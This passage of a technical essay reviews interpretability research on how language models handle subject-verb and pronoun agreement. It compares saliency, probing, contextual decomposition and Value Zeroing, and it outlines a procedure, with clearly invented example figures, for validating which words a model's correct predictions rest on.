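| Number passed from "fact" to "recovery" | changes to plural | still singular |
| Wrong scores, model uses the subject | changes to plural | still singular |

(Making "recovery" plural also means changing "was a", so a clean comparison would need a different wording.)

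The shortcut is the simplest explanation, but other figures from Ding and Koehn suggest that models don't generally rely on it. A model that always predicted the number of the noun nearest to the verb would be right in only about half of their newspaper sentences, whereas the full transformer was right in 92%. The distilled model might still use the shortcut, or the shortcut might come from the new output layer that Ding and Koehn trained to predict number, because that layer learned from ordinary Wikipedia text, where the nearest noun is often the subject.

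The full transformer's results fit better with redundant cues. Its accuracy fell from 92% on newspaper sentences to 59% on templates with one singular and one plural noun, where other words offer much less help. But as with "These casseroles", we can't tell from the scores whether "fact" alone would have been enough.

Transformers do move grammatical number from one position to another. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports that swapping the vector at the subject in an early layer of Gemma changes the number of the predicted verb. It also reports that one attention head writes the subject's number at the last position along a single direction. The route can differ between otherwise identical models. Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sentences with one unambiguous subject and no other reliable sign of the verb's number. In three training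 runs, blocking a single attention link between subject and verb reduced accuracy to about 50%. In a fourth, part of the information took another route through the lower layer.

As with "keys" and "cabinet", the grammatical number of "fact" has to reach the last word, "recovery", to affect the prediction, but this alone doesn't explain the saliency scores. Ding and Koehn calculated gradients for the input word vectors, before any information has moved between words, so the gradients should trace the number back to "fact". "Recovery" could still get a high score if it affects how much information the attention step takes from "fact", since the gradients would then reflect the influence of both words.

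The three methods agree on "recovery", but they all multiply a gradient by the input and may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. SmoothGrad performed best with this distilled model. On the number templates it passed the plausibility test in 92% of cases, but when the nouns changed, its scores for correct predictions correlated at only 0.57. The scores could therefore well be wrong, although I think redundant cues are the more likely explanation.

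One example shows only that such a case can occur. Ding and Koehn don't report how often the highest score falls on a noun other than the subject.

### When singular is the default

A model could also get the "fact" sentence right without relying on any of its words, if it predicts the singular whenever it finds no clear sign of a plural. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, looked for such default answers with contextual decomposition. This method splits every internal vector of an LSTM into a part β that comes from a chosen word or phrase and a part γ that comes from everything else. The scores of the possible next words are then

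z = Dβ + Dγ + b,

where D is the final layer and b holds a constant for each word. Dβ is the contribution of the chosen phrase.

The split is difficult where the network applies a curved function to a sum. The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. Take tanh(1 + 0.5), which is about 0.91. The first input raises the result by 0.76 if it comes first and by 0.44 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.60. The second input gets the rest, about 0.30.

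Products are another difficulty, because an LSTM multiplies stored information by the value of a gate. The information may come from the subject while the gate depends on other words. The original 2018 method assigns such mixed terms to γ. Jumelet and colleagues assign them to β when the stored information comes from the chosen phrase. In "The boys near the car greet", the subject determines the form of the verb, but the words in between determine when a verb should come.

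They also separated out the network's constants, the biases in its gates and memory. This let them ask which verb form the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues would choose if it had only the subject's contribution, or only that of the constants:

| Sentence type | Full network correct | Subject only | Constants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, no other noun | 100% | 73% | 97% |
| Plural subject, no other noun | 100% | 100% | 33% |
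| Singular subject, singular noun between | 99% | 93% | 100% |
| Singular subject, plural noun between | 87% | 90% | 99% |
| Plural subject, singular noun between | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Plural subject, plural noun between | 99% | 100% | 7% |

The constants alone nearly always favour the singular, and the LSTM needs information from the subject to predict a plural verb. In the simplest sentences with a singular subject, the subject's contribution alone favours the correct verb form only 73% of the time, although the full network is always correct. A correct plural verb is therefore better evidence than a correct singular verb that this LSTM used the subject.

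Pronouns show the same pattern. After sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because", the constants alone always gave "he" a higher score than "she". The full network scored "he" higher in only 1% of sentences when both people were unambiguously female, but in 85% when both had stereotypically female occupations.

Frequency alone doesn't explain the default. "He" was nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text, but plural verb forms were over five times as common as singular ones, even though the singular is the default. (English plural forms such as "greet" are also infinitives, which may have inflated that count.) How strong the default appears also depends on the calculation. Removing the constants cuts accuracy on the simplest singular sentences to 8% if the constants always come first in the averaging, as in the original method, but leaves it at 70% if the averaging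 covers all orders.

*Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021) extended contextual decomposition to a recurrent network with a single attention head, which is simpler than a transformer. For each sentence, the paper tested whether the subject contributed more to the correct verb form than to the wrong one. English singular subjects contributed more to the correct form in 89% to 100% of sentences, depending on the construction. Plural subjects did so in only 2% to 16%, although the network chose the right plural verb in 66% to 99%.

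The network was no worse at plural verbs than at singular ones, even though this pattern looks like a singular default. Kersten and colleagues leave the cause open. Perhaps the method adds a general lean towards the singular to every subject's score. Suppose this lean is worth 1.0 and a plural subject reduces it by 0.6. The plural subject's score would still lean towards the singular by 0.4, although its number had pushed the prediction towards the plural. Comparing the singular and plural versions of the same sentence would reveal the 0.6 reduction.

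### Two kinds of agreement in French

French has two kinds of agreement that look alike but follow different rules. In "Les chats que Noûr aime bien jouent" ("The cats that Noûr likes a lot play"), the verb "jouent" is plural because its subject, "chats", is plural. The pronoun "que" doesn't affect the verb's number. In "Il aime les chats que Noûr a adoptés" ("He loves the cats that Noûr has adopted"), the participle "adoptés" agrees with its object, "que", because the object comes before it, and "que" gets its number from "chats".

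*Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations* (Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé, 2023) used this contrast to test whether a transformer follows grammar or only word order. The 16-layer model, trained on French Wikipedia and tested on literary texts, chose the right form for 98.9% of verbs and 94.6% of participles.

Those figures are less impressive next to five simple rules, such as agreeing with the first noun, the nearest noun or the number that occurs most often. The best rule, agreeing with the noun before the nearest "que", is right for 91.6% of the verbs and 95.7% of the participles, and it is more accurate than the transformer on participles. Li and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences by how many of the five rules give the right answer. In one of the hardest, the subject is "men", but the sentence begins with "this evening" and mentions a road and a king,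 so every rule wrongly gives the singular.

They then blocked attention to particular words, but only at the moment when the model predicts the target:

| What the model can't attend to | Verb, all sentences | Verb, all five rules fail | Participle, all sentences | Participle, all five rules fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 98.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% | 73.8% |
| The noun and its modifiers | 89.1% | 67.9% | 71.4% | 33.1% |
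| "que" | 96.7% | 89.3% | 78.8% | 30.8% |
| The noun, its modifiers and "que" | 86.0% | 63.8% | 66.9% | 10.0% |
| All other words in between | 82.0% | 51.0% | 87.1% | 63.0% |

Blocking "que" makes the model's predictions much worse for participles but only a little worse for verbs, as the grammar would suggest. This is good evidence that the model treats the two patterns differently, though distance may explain some of the difference. On average, 11 words separate the subject from its verb and only 5 separate the noun from the participle, so more words could carry information about number to the verb.

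The last row matters for the "fact" sentence. For verbs, the words between subject and verb are more important at the moment of prediction than the subject. Linear probes could read the target's number from these words with 93% accuracy, so they may be carrying the subject's number, as in BERT. A method that scores words by their vectors in later layers would then favor these words over the subject, even though the subject supplied the number. Li and colleagues suggest that the model also uses these words to detect where the relative clause ends. The experiment can't separate the two roles, because blocking a word removes both kinds of information.

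The 10% in the table also looks like the result of defaulting to the singular. Of the participles for which all five rules fail, 99% are plural, so the model chose the singular about nine times out of ten without the noun and "que". Singular verbs are five to ten times as common as plural ones in written French, so frequency could explain this default.

### Nonsense sentences with an attractor

Li and colleagues also tested their transformer on nonsense versions of the French sentences, made in much the same way as those of Gulordava and colleagues. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.9% to 95.5% on verbs and from 94.6% to 93.9% on participles.

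Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, got a much worse result in English. They filled Marvin and Linzen's templates with random words, producing sentences such as "The gift in the origins reflects". For each template they made 10,000 sentences, half singular and half plural, and any noun between the subject and verb differed from the subject in number. BERT mostly did well when there was no such noun, but its accuracy dropped close to chance when there was one, although it handled the original, meaningful sentences well.

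The two results conflict less than they seem to. All five simple rules give the right answer in over half of the French sentences about verbs, and Li and colleagues don't report the nonsense results separately for the hard ones. The 95.5% average could therefore hide a much larger drop on sentences like those that BERT failed.

The English test may also have been slightly too harsh. One of the nine nonsense examples printed in the paper marks "flows" as the correct verb for "bombings", and another contains "the cage examine". If these mistakes are also in the test data, they lowered BERT's accuracy on sentences with object relative clauses. But they can't explain the drop for simpler templates such as the one about the gift.

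Lasri and colleagues also took natural Wikipedia sentences and replaced one word at a time. In sentences with an attractor, replacing the subject with another noun of the same number had little effect on BERT's performance. Replacing the verb or a nearby word could make it much worse, even when the nearby word belonged to a separate clause and shouldn't affect agreement. BERT also often did better on Wikipedia sentences, which it had seen in training, than on Marvin and Linzen's. Some of its success may therefore depend on familiar word sequences near the verb.

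This doesn't mean that BERT ignores the subject, because the replacement noun had the same number, and a model that relied entirely on the subject's number would also be unaffected. Lasri and colleagues warn against concluding that BERT can't learn grammar. Some linguists hold that human grammar is also partly tied to particular words. People might make similar mistakes on these sentences, but the study didn't test this.

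### How much do attractors rule out?

Defenders of the behavioural evidence reply that sentences with attractors already rule out simple shortcuts such as agreeing with the nearest noun. BERT passed such tests almost perfectly on the 2016 Wikipedia sentences, and Millière notes that several attractors in a row didn't noticeably lower its accuracy. Baroni concludes from networks' success on long-distance agreement and on nonsense sentences that they must extract rules "at a rather abstract level". *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) claims more cautiously that they learn some abstract generalisations but lack perfect competence.

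The reply works only if the attractor is the noun nearest to the verb. In the "fact" sentence, the attractor is "years", but the nearest noun is singular, so agreeing with the nearest noun still gives the correct verb. Even an attractor right before the verb rules out only some shortcuts. In "The keys to the cabinet", agreeing with the first noun gives the correct verb.

The hardest French sentences are much better evidence for the defenders. All five rules fail on them, and defaulting to the singular doesn't help either, because 96% of the subjects are plural. The transformer still chose the right verb in 94.1% of them. However, there are only 269 of these sentences, and a more complicated rule might succeed where the five fail. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) raises this possibility for language models in general, pointing out that even Chinchilla, a large model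 from 2022, often failed on harder grammatical tasks.

Testing models on invented nouns rules out another shortcut, because a model can't have learned which verbs usually follow a word it has never seen. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) replaces the subjects of 2,800 sentence pairs with "wug" and "wugs" and puts up to three attractors before the verb. It concludes that models have learned more than which words tend to occur together.

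A model can pass all these tests and still be influenced by the wrong noun. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) found that attractors affect the predictions of 11 open-weight transformers. The effects resemble those in people when the attractor is in a phrase like "to the cabinets", but not when it is in an object relative clause. A model might also follow the subject when the nouns differ in number but take the number from the nearest noun when they match.

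## Combining probing and saliency in validated cases

Ding and Koehn end their discussion of the "fact" sentence by proposing that, if a saliency method has proved reliable for a given model and type of sentence, researchers could use it to find out which words led to the predictions that probing studies count as correct. A validated case is a combination of model, method and sentence type that has passed the tests. Ding and Koehn left the proposal to future work and didn't describe how to carry it out.

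Probes don't show whether a model uses the information they detect, and saliency scores don't show which property of a word mattered, so each method could supply something the other lacks. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of a Dutch BERT, illustrates the limits of probing alone. It used linear probes and found that gender cues in the context often fail to override the gender the model already associates with a word. It applies this conclusion only to the model's representations, because it didn't measure performance on any task that uses them.

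### A reconstructed procedure

The steps below are a reconstruction of how the proposal could work. Ding and Koehn supply the aim and most of the tests, but not the order of the steps.

1. Choose one exact model and write sentence openings in which a single word fixes the verb's form, such as "The keys to the cabinet".
2. Score the words of these openings with several saliency methods. Keep only the methods that pass tests of plausibility and faithfulness, with pass marks set beforehand.
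3. Collect natural sentences in which the model chooses the correct verb form, and score their words with the methods that passed.
4. Sort the sentences by the word with the highest score: the subject, another same-feature noun, or something else.
5. Probe the vectors at that word for the subject's number.
6. Change the number of one noun at a time, then of both, and see whether the model's choice changes.

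The tests have to use the model under study, because results carry over poorly from one model to another. Ding and Koehn found that, on newspaper sentences, Integrated Gradients tended to work better in deeper transformers and SmoothGrad in shallower ones. Even two snapshots of the same model can differ internally. Yao and colleagues followed a Pythia model through training and found that two attention heads in the last layer carried the subject's number at first. By step 18,000, a head in an earlier layer had become the most important, although the model had been choosing the right verbs since step 2,000.

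Arras and colleagues provide more recent evidence for the same caution. They scored correct predictions from a set of about 29,000 natural sentences and checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

| Method | BERT, base | GPT-2, small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 87% | 69% |
| Relevance propagation | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
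| Gradient, length of the vector | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |

ALTI-Logit is the best choice for GPT-2 but not for Llama, and Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why. They left out SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients because both have settings that a researcher can't tune without knowing the right answer. Openings with a single cue would supply that answer.

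In the "fact" sentence, both "fact" and "recovery" are singular, so a probe that outputs "singular" at "recovery" may be detecting that noun's own number rather than the number of "fact". To avoid this, the researcher has to train and test the probe on openings where the two nouns vary independently in number.

With that precaution, the probe can help distinguish between two explanations that changing the nouns leaves open. Suppose the other noun has the highest saliency score, but only a change to the subject reverses the choice of verb. Either information about the subject's number had moved to the other noun's position, or the saliency scores are wrong. If the probe's output at the other noun doesn't change with the subject's number, the information probably never moved there, and the scores are more likely to be wrong. If the output does change, the researcher still has to swap the vector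 at that position between the singular and plural versions, because the model may not use information that the probe can read. The researcher should also use saliency scores for vectors in later layers in this case, because scores for the input vectors would trace the number back to the subject.

### Nine hundred correct predictions

In an invented example, a model chooses the correct verb form in 900 natural sentences. A validated saliency method gives the highest score to the subject in 780 of them, to another noun with the same feature in 90, and to something else in 30. A probing study would assume that the model relied on the subject in all 900, but the scores suggest that it did so in only 87%.

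Even a validated method makes mistakes, though, and they affect this estimate. Let r be the share of predictions that really rest on the subject. Let s be the share of those in which the method ranks the subject first, and f the share of the others in which it does so by mistake. The observed share is then

q = s·r + f·(1 − r), so r = (q − f) / (s − f).

If s = 95% and f = 5%, the observed 780 out of 900 imply that about 817 predictions rest on the subject and 83 don't. If s = 90% and f = 10%, only about 38 don't. Assuming a slightly less accurate method cuts the estimated number of suspicious predictions by more than half. Openings with a single cue give an estimate of s. Estimating f requires sentences in which the model demonstrably relies on another word, such as those where an attractor causes an error.

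The next step is to change the nouns. For the 90 sentences in which another noun scored highest, the results might look like this:

| Change that reverses the choice of verb | Predictions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the change to the subject | 38 | number passed on, or wrong scores |
| Only the change to the other noun | 17 | shortcut |
| Either change | 9 | the model needs both nouns |
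| Neither alone, but both together | 20 | redundant cues |
| Not even both together | 6 | other words, or a default |

Counting all 90 as shortcuts would overstate the number of shortcuts fivefold. Suppose also that changing the subject's number reverses the choice of verb in 750 of the 780 sentences where the subject scored highest, and in 21 of the 30 where the highest score fell elsewhere. Then 750 + 38 + 9 + 21 = 818 predictions, or 91%, depend on the subject's number, meaning that changing it alone is enough to change the verb.

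### The "fact" sentence, step by step

The "fact" sentence might not pass the tests. The distilled transformer with SmoothGrad did well on plausibility, but its scores correlated at only 0.57 when the nouns changed. Ding and Koehn set no pass mark, but if it were 0.6, the researcher would discard this combination and make no claim about the sentence.

With a mark of 0.5, the sentence stays in and joins the group in which another same-feature noun, "recovery", scores highest. Changing its nouns requires some rewording, because "there was a recovery" contains other singular words and "the facts that" is unusual English. "The claim that prices fell two years ago despite the recovery" avoids both problems. This is a new sentence, so the researcher has to score it again and continue only if "recovery" still comes first. Here are invented values for the log ratio of the singular verb to the plural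 one:

| Subject | Other noun | Log ratio | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim | recovery | 2.0 | singular |
| claims | recovery | 0.4 | singular |
| claim | recoveries | 0.9 | singular |
| claims | recoveries | −0.7 | plural |

Neither change alone reverses the choice, but both together do, so the two nouns are redundant cues. Making the subject plural lowers the log ratio by 1.6, while making the other noun plural lowers it by only 1.1. In this example the model therefore relied more on the subject than on "recovery", and the saliency scores had the two in the wrong order. The model also chooses the wrong verb after "claims … recovery", so its correct answer to the original opening made it look more capable than it is.

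### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues came close to carrying out the testing half of this programme in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). They introduced Value Zeroing and checked it against known cues, a probe and an intervention.

In a transformer's attention step, the vector at position i collects information from each word j:

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the information that word j offers, called its value vector, and αᵢⱼ is the weight it receives. Value Zeroing sets one vⱼ to zero, leaves all the weights as they were and computes the rest of the layer. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original:

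Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(new output, original output).

Suppose the original output is (3, 4), and it becomes (3, 0) without the value of "keys" and (2.5, 4) without the value of "to". The cosines are 0.6 and 0.996, so "keys" gets a score of 0.4 and "to" a score of 0.004. Deleting a word from the input would also change the attention weights, which would make it harder to tell what caused the difference.

Mohebbi and colleagues took 4,276 sentences from five agreement sets in BLiMP, fine-tuned a copy of BERT on half of them and tested on the other half. They hid the target word, such as "do" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", and used a program to mark the cue, here "pictures". BERT chose the correct form 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% afterwards. Value Zeroing, a method for tracing information between words, gave the cue more weight than the other such methods did, while raw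 attention weights did worse than random scores.

To compare this with probing, they trained a probe in each layer to read the cue's number at the hidden word and measured its success by description length. Across layers, the probe's success correlated at 0.65 with the weight that Value Zeroing gave to the cue, and at 0.64 in the fine-tuned model. In the fine-tuned model, the probe improved noticeably at layers 4 and 9, where Value Zeroing also showed more use of the cue.

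For three gradient methods, including gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the correlation was strongly negative, between −0.77 and −1.00. Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that these methods are unreliable for single layers, but the gradients may be correctly measuring something else. Lasri and colleagues found with amnesic probing that BERT stops using the grammatical number at the subject's position once it has moved that information elsewhere. In a late layer, the gradient for the cue's vector should therefore be small, while a probe at the hidden word should do well.

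The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. Mohebbi and colleagues replaced each word with a blank and compared the resulting drop in the correct form's probability with the word's score. Value Zeroing correlated with the drop at 0.26 before fine-tuning and 0.31 afterwards, better than any other method they tried, but this leaves most of the variation unexplained. In one sentence, blanking "pictures" removed nearly all of the probability the model gave to "were". Value Zeroing also highlighted "pictures", while the gradient methods tended to highlight "hat", an attractor. Mohebbi and colleagues accept that there is no gold standard for what happens inside a model, and they tested only models that read the words on both sides of the target.

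Value Zeroing also doesn't measure the model's output. A word could turn the vector at the target a long way without affecting the choice between "do" and "does". Showing that the model uses the word still requires an intervention.

### Several cues for one pronoun

Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, added such an intervention and applied both methods to correct predictions with more than one cue. They used short biographies from Wikipedia. In one, about the actor Ron Masak, the model has to predict the "his" in a phrase about his work, and the earlier cues are his first name, his last name, "actor" and "He". They kept only texts in which the model predicted the right pronoun, and built a balanced test set with 287 texts for each number of cues from two to six.

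Value Zeroing measured how much each cue contributed to the vector at the target. For the intervention, Amirzadeh and colleagues wrote a second version of each text with the opposite gender throughout, so that "actor" became "actress" and a female name replaced the male one. They then ran the original text, but took one word's value vector in one layer from the second version. The score for word j is

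p − p′ⱼ,

where p is the original probability of the correct pronoun and p′ⱼ its probability after the exchange.

Both methods indicated that BERT relied mostly on the first cues and GPT-2 on the last ones. The pattern in the Value Zeroing scores remained when "he" or "she" replaced the names, so BERT's preference isn't just for first names. In texts with only two cues, however, exchanging the first cue had the larger effect on GPT-2. Amirzadeh and colleagues point out that the second cue in these texts is a surname, which rarely reveals gender.

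This is good evidence that different models can rely on different words to produce a correct pronoun. It is weaker evidence for their broader claim about two classes of model, since they tested only one small model of each kind. The averages also hide variation. For example, GPT-2 made some use of the first name in the text about Ron Masak. The GPT-2 results are not strictly a validated case, because Mohebbi and colleagues had checked Value Zeroing only on models like BERT. The exchange of value vectors partly makes up for this.

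The study also answers a slightly different question from the one the "fact" sentence raises. All the cues in a biography refer to the same person, so a model can reasonably rely on any of them. In the "fact" sentence, however, "recovery" has no grammatical connection with the verb. Applying the same two methods to verbs, with an unrelated noun of the same number in each sentence, would be closer to Ding and Koehn's proposal.

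### Deciding in advance what should count

Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, took a related approach to reading comprehension. They count a model as competent only if it gives the right answer, relies mainly on information a competent human would find relevant, and keeps doing so in unfamiliar contexts. They decided which words should matter before looking at any scores. When the question is "Which film came out earlier?", followed by two titles, one such word is "earlier".

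They combined two kinds of evidence. They replaced "earlier" with "later", which should reverse the answer, and they measured whether the expected words had significantly higher saliency scores than certain other words in the question. If the model answered both versions correctly and the expected words scored higher, they counted the evidence as aligned. Answer quality in the table is F1, a measure of the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one:

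| Model | F1: original | F1: opposite word | F1: opposite word not in training | Aligned, Integrated Gradients | Aligned, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 86% | 16% |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 | 82% | 42% |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 | 84% | 69% |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 34% | 66% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 | 34% | 67% |

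(The alignment figures presumably cover only questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, since BERT-small could hardly reach 86% otherwise.)

Integrated Gradients indicates that the larger models rely on the expected words less often, while deletion, which replaces each word with a mask, indicates that they rely on them more often. A researcher who had used only one method would have reported a clear trend. Ding and Koehn's initial tests are meant to prevent this, but nobody had first checked the methods on these models with simpler questions.

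Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients may be unreliable here, since deletion fits the other results better. But they also consider that the Integrated Gradients scores may be right. BERT-small gave exactly the right answer to 87% of the original questions with "earlier", "first" or "older", which are common in the training data, and to only 28% of the rest. Strong reliance on the expected word may therefore reflect a memorised pattern. The way they combined the scores may also have contributed, because they used the length of each word's score vector, which can't distinguish words that favour the answer from words that count against it.

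The last test in the table is a useful addition to the procedure for agreement, because a model can pass every test with known nouns and still have learned a rule for particular words. The four larger models handled familiar opposites well but did much worse with opposites missing from the training data. BERT-small did badly with both.

### Scoring neurons instead of words

The studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly apply the idea to parts of the model. Yao and colleagues scored each neuron in a Pythia model by

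v · ∂m/∂v,

where v is the neuron's activation and m is the log ratio of the correct verb to the wrong one. This is gradient times input for a neuron instead of a word, except that they calculated the gradient on a simplified, locally linear version of the model. They treat the scores only as a "hypothesis generator" and use interventions to decide which neurons matter.

Yao and colleagues kept 18 of 21 candidate neurons, most of them found with the scores and a few with another method. They had identified these neurons and one attention head using only openings like "The keys to the cabinet", so they tested these components on other material. In sentences with relative clauses, swapping the components' values between singular and plural versions shifted the verb preference 80% to 89% as far as swapping the subject did. In 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, it shifted the preference 82%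 as far. The same components failed in templates with an added adverb. Yao and colleagues say that the selection involved judgement calls and that these components aren't the model's complete mechanism for agreement.

*RelP* (2025), which introduced this scoring method, applied it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these features. For subject-verb agreement in a small Pythia model, the method found more faithful circuits than Integrated Gradients did. This was true for circuits of neurons and for circuits of features that left out the autoencoder's errors.

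The other steps are still necessary when neurons have interpretable labels. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists the neurons with high scores on an agreement task and describes what activates them. Some descriptions fit the task, such as those of a neuron that responds after plural nouns and another that responds to "They". But the list also includes a neuron whose description mentions numbers followed by a comma. Either the description misses what this neuron contributes, or the neuron contributes something other than the subject's grammatical number.

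*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* follows the order of the procedure most closely, but uses interventions instead of saliency. It first tested several ways of changing grammatical number inside a model using real nouns, then applied them to invented nouns that the model had learned afterwards. The interventions generally still shifted the model's verb choice in the right direction. Whether the model had learned the noun's number from text or pictures made no significant difference.

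In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie (2026) found that different methods for scoring the features of sparse autoencoders correlated well with one another (0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the measured effects of interventions. The scores could detect sentiment that Xie had added to a sentence, but were close to chance at locating where he had removed it. Xie studied sentiment rather than grammatical agreement, but the finding is a reason not to trust "recovery" of a cue merely because three related methods all point to it.

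### Does a test with one cue carry over to many?

The procedure tests a saliency method on openings with one cue and then applies it to sentences with several. A method that works perfectly on single cues can fail when cues are redundant. In "These casseroles", for example, the gradient can be zero for both plural words even though the model relies on them. Ding and Koehn's results give some reason for concern, since SmoothGrad on the LSTM passed the plausibility test for 95% of the templates but only 78% of the newspaper sentences.

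One can answer this by extending the tests in small steps. Starting from "The keys to the cabinet", the researcher makes one more word plural at a time, as in "These keys to the cabinet" or "The keys to the cabinets", and compares the scores with the effects of changing each plural word alone and both together. If the scores stop matching the effects once a second cue is present, they are validated only for sentences with one cue. Yao and colleagues' neurons worked on Wikipedia sentences, which suggests that results from one template can carry over to natural text. But the neurons failed with an added adverb, so a researcher shouldn't assume that results will carry over.

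### Does the selection favour the subject?

Another objection is that the procedure looks circular, because it keeps the methods that point to the subject and then reports that models rely on the subject.

In paired openings with a single cue, a model that chooses correctly after both "key" and "keys" must be using that noun, so the expectation that the subject matters doesn't depend on an assumption about the model. The procedure selects among methods and doesn't drop any of the 900 predictions because the subject had a low score. A method that always favours subjects would fail on wrong predictions, where the attractor should score highest.

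These replies don't protect tests such as the one by Arras and colleagues, which penalises a method for correctly reporting a shortcut. Results can also depend heavily on which word is counted as the right answer. An earlier benchmark mistakenly used the first subject in each sentence, even if it belonged to another verb. After Arras and colleagues corrected this, ALTI-Logit's average reciprocal rank for the subject in GPT-2 rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. Another safeguard would be to train a model that is known to agree with the nearest noun and check that the scores reveal this. Arras and colleagues similarly suggest supplementing their benchmark with artificial tasks and hand-built models.

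### Is it the model or the probe?

Because Ding and Koehn's scores explain a newly trained output layer, the word with the highest score may not be the one behind the model's own choice of verb. With J again standing for the effect of a word's vector on the final vector h, the two gradients are

Jᵀ(w_plural − w_singular) for the probe and Jᵀ(u_are − u_is) for the model.

Everything up to h is the same, so any difference comes from the two directions in brackets. Contrastive scores avoid the problem, but a single pair of verbs may be unusual, so averaging over many pairs would be better. Researchers can also compute both kinds of score and set aside the sentences in which the highest-scoring word differs between them. The probe for the subject's number is still useful at the highest-scoring word, but there it only has to show what information is present.

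### Why not use interventions alone?

If interventions have to confirm the saliency scores, one could skip the scores and change the words directly. Madsen and colleagues already treat interventions as the standard, because they define scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of interventions. In the invented example, changing the subject in all 900 sentences would have been enough to find the 818 predictions that depend on it.

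The objection is largely right about where the evidence comes from, but someone still has to decide what to change next for the other 82 predictions. A 30-word opening has 30 single words, 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three to test, and redundant cues may only show up when several words change at once. There are many more candidates inside a model. The Pythia model that Yao and colleagues studied has 131,072 neurons of the relevant kind at each position, and gradient scores rank them all without a separate intervention for each one. This saves so much computation that researchers can find cues no one had thought of testing.

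When researchers use saliency scores to choose which words to test, they can miss a word that matters but gets a low score. Yao and colleagues reduced this risk by adding candidates from a different method. For agreement, a researcher could also estimate how many cues the scores miss by changing a random sample of low-scoring nouns and counting how often the verb changes.
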